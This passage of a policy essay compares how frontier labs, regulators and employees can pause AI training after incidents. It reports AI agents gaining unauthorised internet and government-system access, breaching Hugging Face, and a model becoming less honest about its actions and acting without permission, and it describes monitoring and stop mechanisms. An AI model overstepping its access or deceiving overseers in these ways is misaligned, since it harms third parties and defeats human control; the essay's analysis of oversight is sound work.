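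| 20 September: an agent got unauthorised internet access during training | Within 15 minutes | Stopped the run and paused training of its most capable models until 1 October |
| September: internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deception than in the previous model | During testing | Shelved the release, as reported on 28 September |

OpenAI made all these decisions itself. The dates in the table come mostly from its own statements, so they show when OpenAI says it knew.

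The longest delays came before anyone at OpenAI had noticed a problem, and a framework that sets out who can stop a model doesn't help until someone at the company knows about the incident. The Australian government heard about the Medicare access 84 days after it happened. OpenAI was unaware of it for at least half of that time, and another 10 to 40 days passed after it found out, depending on when in August that was. OpenAI also didn't catch the July attack while it was happening, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

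OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to the July attack and the tests of Astra. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, although the attack had made them more urgent. According to Fortune, OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the best evidence that a pre-set trigger can work. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's development because its framework required it to. The company acted without the proof of danger that NASA's managers had waited for with the O-rings.

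The halt was short, though. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the finding. The company may have done everything necessary in that time, but the people who wanted to continue were also the ones who judged whether the new safeguards were good enough.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case is harder to interpret. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less honest about what it had done and would continue tasks without asking permission. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes her and congratulates OpenAI for publicly shelving the model. Altman said the decision was in the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. If so, OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to shelve it, and the case is weak evidence of what the company would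 do if its safety staff were worried about a model that customers loved.

### Can an alert stop a training run automatically?

After July, OpenAI set up a narrower trigger for pausing work that operates much faster than its framework. Software monitors the company's models as they work and reports any likely breach of an important security boundary to safety, security and research staff. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the work.

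This rule rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever disputes the alert, whereas at Thiokol the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe. A researcher who stops a colleague's work can also cite the rule, without claiming to be sure there is a problem.

The rule for when to act shows why OpenAI should accept many false alarms of this kind. If pausing a job for a few hours wastes $1 million and an escape that nobody stops does $500 million of damage, staff should pause whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1 in 500. A two-week pause across the whole company might cost $1 billion, which OpenAI could justify only if it feared a much larger harm. If that harm were $100 billion, the threshold would be 1 in 100.

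The September incident suggests that detection has improved. The monitoring system flagged the problem within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July attack through the new system, which raised an alert at a point more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after learning what the attack looked like, so the replay may not show how well it would detect a different kind of attack.

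*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central system, which OpenAI announced in November, that can cut off a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Stopping a job quickly is therefore no longer the main problem, but OpenAI still has to notice that something is wrong and be willing to stop work because of it.

OpenAI has proposed further changes that would make stopping easier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that companies should have to document why a frontier training run is safe before continuing it. Several senior people, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the document, and each should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

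If the three reviewers made mistakes independently, at the error rates in the earlier five-person alarm example, they would veto 94% of dangerous runs and 27% of safe ones. But they work for the same chief executive and read the same document, so they will probably make some of the same mistakes. OpenAI also suggests judging research leaders partly on safety in their performance reviews. This could matter as much as the veto, because it would give the people running the training a personal reason to want a good safety case.

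OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release.

Outsiders have confirmed only some of this. In a trial review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not checked the fixes. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

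### Can anyone outside the company order a stop?

#### Evaluators and the White House accord

In September Amodei and Altman promised to admit independent evaluators, who were supposed to have the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo's team of six will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz approves of the choice of evaluators but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

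Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, so an employee's worry could reach the public only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm a finding.

Evaluators can publish reports that embarrass a company, but they can't make it stop work. The reports may be quite effective if investors, customers or employees read them. They are less useful in an emergency, because a report that comes out after four months is too late to help when a model is misbehaving today.

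The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives no official the power to halt a training run. President Trump and executives from six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, but it has had some effect, since OpenAI presents its agreements with the evaluators as fulfilling it.

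#### The European Commission

The Commission has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. A developer that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

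These powers mostly cover what companies sell in Europe. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission can't simply order a company in California to stop a training run. It could still influence such a run, because a company is less likely to spend billions training a model it may not be able to sell to Europeans. But the incidents of July and September involved models under test or in training, so the Commission would have had little power to step in while they were happening.

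#### American states

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum European fine for a company with annual sales of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion.

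SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, and most kinds require that someone be hurt. A model that deceives its developer to escape control also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Unauthorised access to a foreign government website might well not qualify, even though that government would want to know immediately.

Developers must follow their own frameworks, but this requirement may not make a promise to pause enforceable, because the companies have kept their promises and their legal duties in separate documents. Anthropic says it handles the requirements of SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI wrote one too, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company will keep using its Preparedness Framework where its practices go beyond the law. If courts enforce only the compliance documents, OpenAI's promise to halt at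 the Critical level may remain voluntary.

In September California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has also passed a law on audits and reporting. These laws should help governments learn about problems sooner, but a duty to report an incident doesn't oblige a developer to stop work.

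No federal law fills the gap. In August, some members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). In September, OpenAI said that AI that speeds up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting.

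### What happens to an employee who raises the alarm?

Anthropic lets its staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. Complaints about the responsible scaling officer can go to a board member. The company promises to protect those who make reports from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. In February it also added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help employees who think they need solid evidence before they speak up.

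Anthropic also shares the full risk report with at least 200 employees. Before July, it had promised the full report to all staff with ordinary clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. The need for secrecy may justify the change, but fewer people can now notice that something important is missing.

OpenAI's framework allows any employee to report suspected violations under a separate policy on raising concerns. At both companies, employees can more easily trust a promise not to retaliate if someone other than the company can enforce it.

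California's SB 53 forbids large AI developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities or a manager about a catastrophic danger. It also requires developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these protections mainly cover people whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower laws. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

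All of this protects an employee who speaks up, but a researcher who may write to the attorney general about a training run still can't stop it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule comes closer to Toyota's cord, because an alert that nobody can explain is supposed to stop the work. The alert also comes from software, so no employee has to risk her career to raise it.

### How do these arrangements compare?

| Arrangement | Trigger | Who decides | Who can overrule them | Protection for whoever raises the alarm |
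|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The company's judgement about a model's abilities, with a duty to delay in only two situations | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | The board; the trust must also approve in some cases | Anonymous reports and a promise not to retaliate |
| OpenAI's framework | The company's judgement that a model is High or Critical | Company leaders, after advice from safety staff | A board committee | An internal policy on raising concerns |
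| OpenAI's monitoring rule | An alert that staff can't show to be false within 30 minutes | Safety, security and research staff | Presumably their managers | The rule itself gives staff a reason to pause |
| EU's AI Act | A breach of the Act or a serious risk | The European Commission | EU courts | EU whistleblower rules |
| California's SB 53 | A breach of the law, such as an unreported incident | The attorney general, who can sue | State courts | Legal protection, mainly for safety staff |

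The monitoring rule has the clearest trigger. Its first step is also small, as in the better factory and hospital schemes, because staff can pause one job without shutting down the company. The two frameworks deal with larger dangers but depend on judgements on which reasonable people could disagree. OpenAI's is firmer than Anthropic's about when to stop, although its exception for rivals could weaken it.

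None of the five gives an outsider control over when dangerous work resumes. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI ended its September pause because it was satisfied with its repairs. OpenAI had tested them by having teams of AI agents attack its defences, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. The test was serious, but OpenAI designed it and judged the results itself.

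### Should companies keep the power to decide?

Companies can act much faster than governments. A person at OpenAI was looking at the September alert within 18 minutes of the problem starting, when no regulator could have known about it. Companies also understand their systems better than anyone else, and the right safeguards change too quickly for a law to list them.

Rules that force a company to stop work after a certain test result can also backfire, because they give the company a reason to run fewer tests or design easier ones. A company that can choose its response has less reason to do this. OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical and announced this within a day. It might have been slower if the announcement had given a government agency control of the model.

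A government could also order a stop for bad reasons, such as to favour a politically friendly company. And if one country forced its companies to pause while others didn't, it would create the same problem that led Anthropic to abandon its promise.

The companies, however, are judging risks that the rest of the world shares. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they made their decisions in August. Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough and that it didn't need to slow down. Perhaps both were right about their own models, but outsiders had no way to check.

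Companies can also change their rules when the rules become inconvenient. Anthropic did so openly and gave reasons, which is better than ignoring a promise. But a trigger set in advance loses much of its value if the company can rewrite it under pressure.

The companies themselves make the most persuasive argument against leaving everything to them. Anthropic says it can't safely promise to stop alone. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back can lose ground to its rivals, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). If they are right, each company's own judgment is least reliable when the danger is greatest, because stopping alone then gives rivals the biggest advantage. A rule that binds all of them would remove that excuse. OpenAI proposes shared thresholds at which every developer must show that its safeguards work, but it leaves the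 thresholds and the tests undecided. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. It could draft such a rule, but governments would have to enforce it on companies that don't join.

The two sides are mostly arguing about different decisions. Stopping a suspicious job takes minutes and is easy to reverse, so the company's own staff should be able to do it on weak evidence. Deciding whether to resume after a serious incident can take days, which is long enough for outside evaluators to check the repairs. A law could let the company decide when to stop but require independent sign-off before it resumes work after a serious incident. Companies would then have some reason to avoid calling an incident serious, so the law would have to define a serious incident by something observable, such as a model accessing a computer it had no permission to use.
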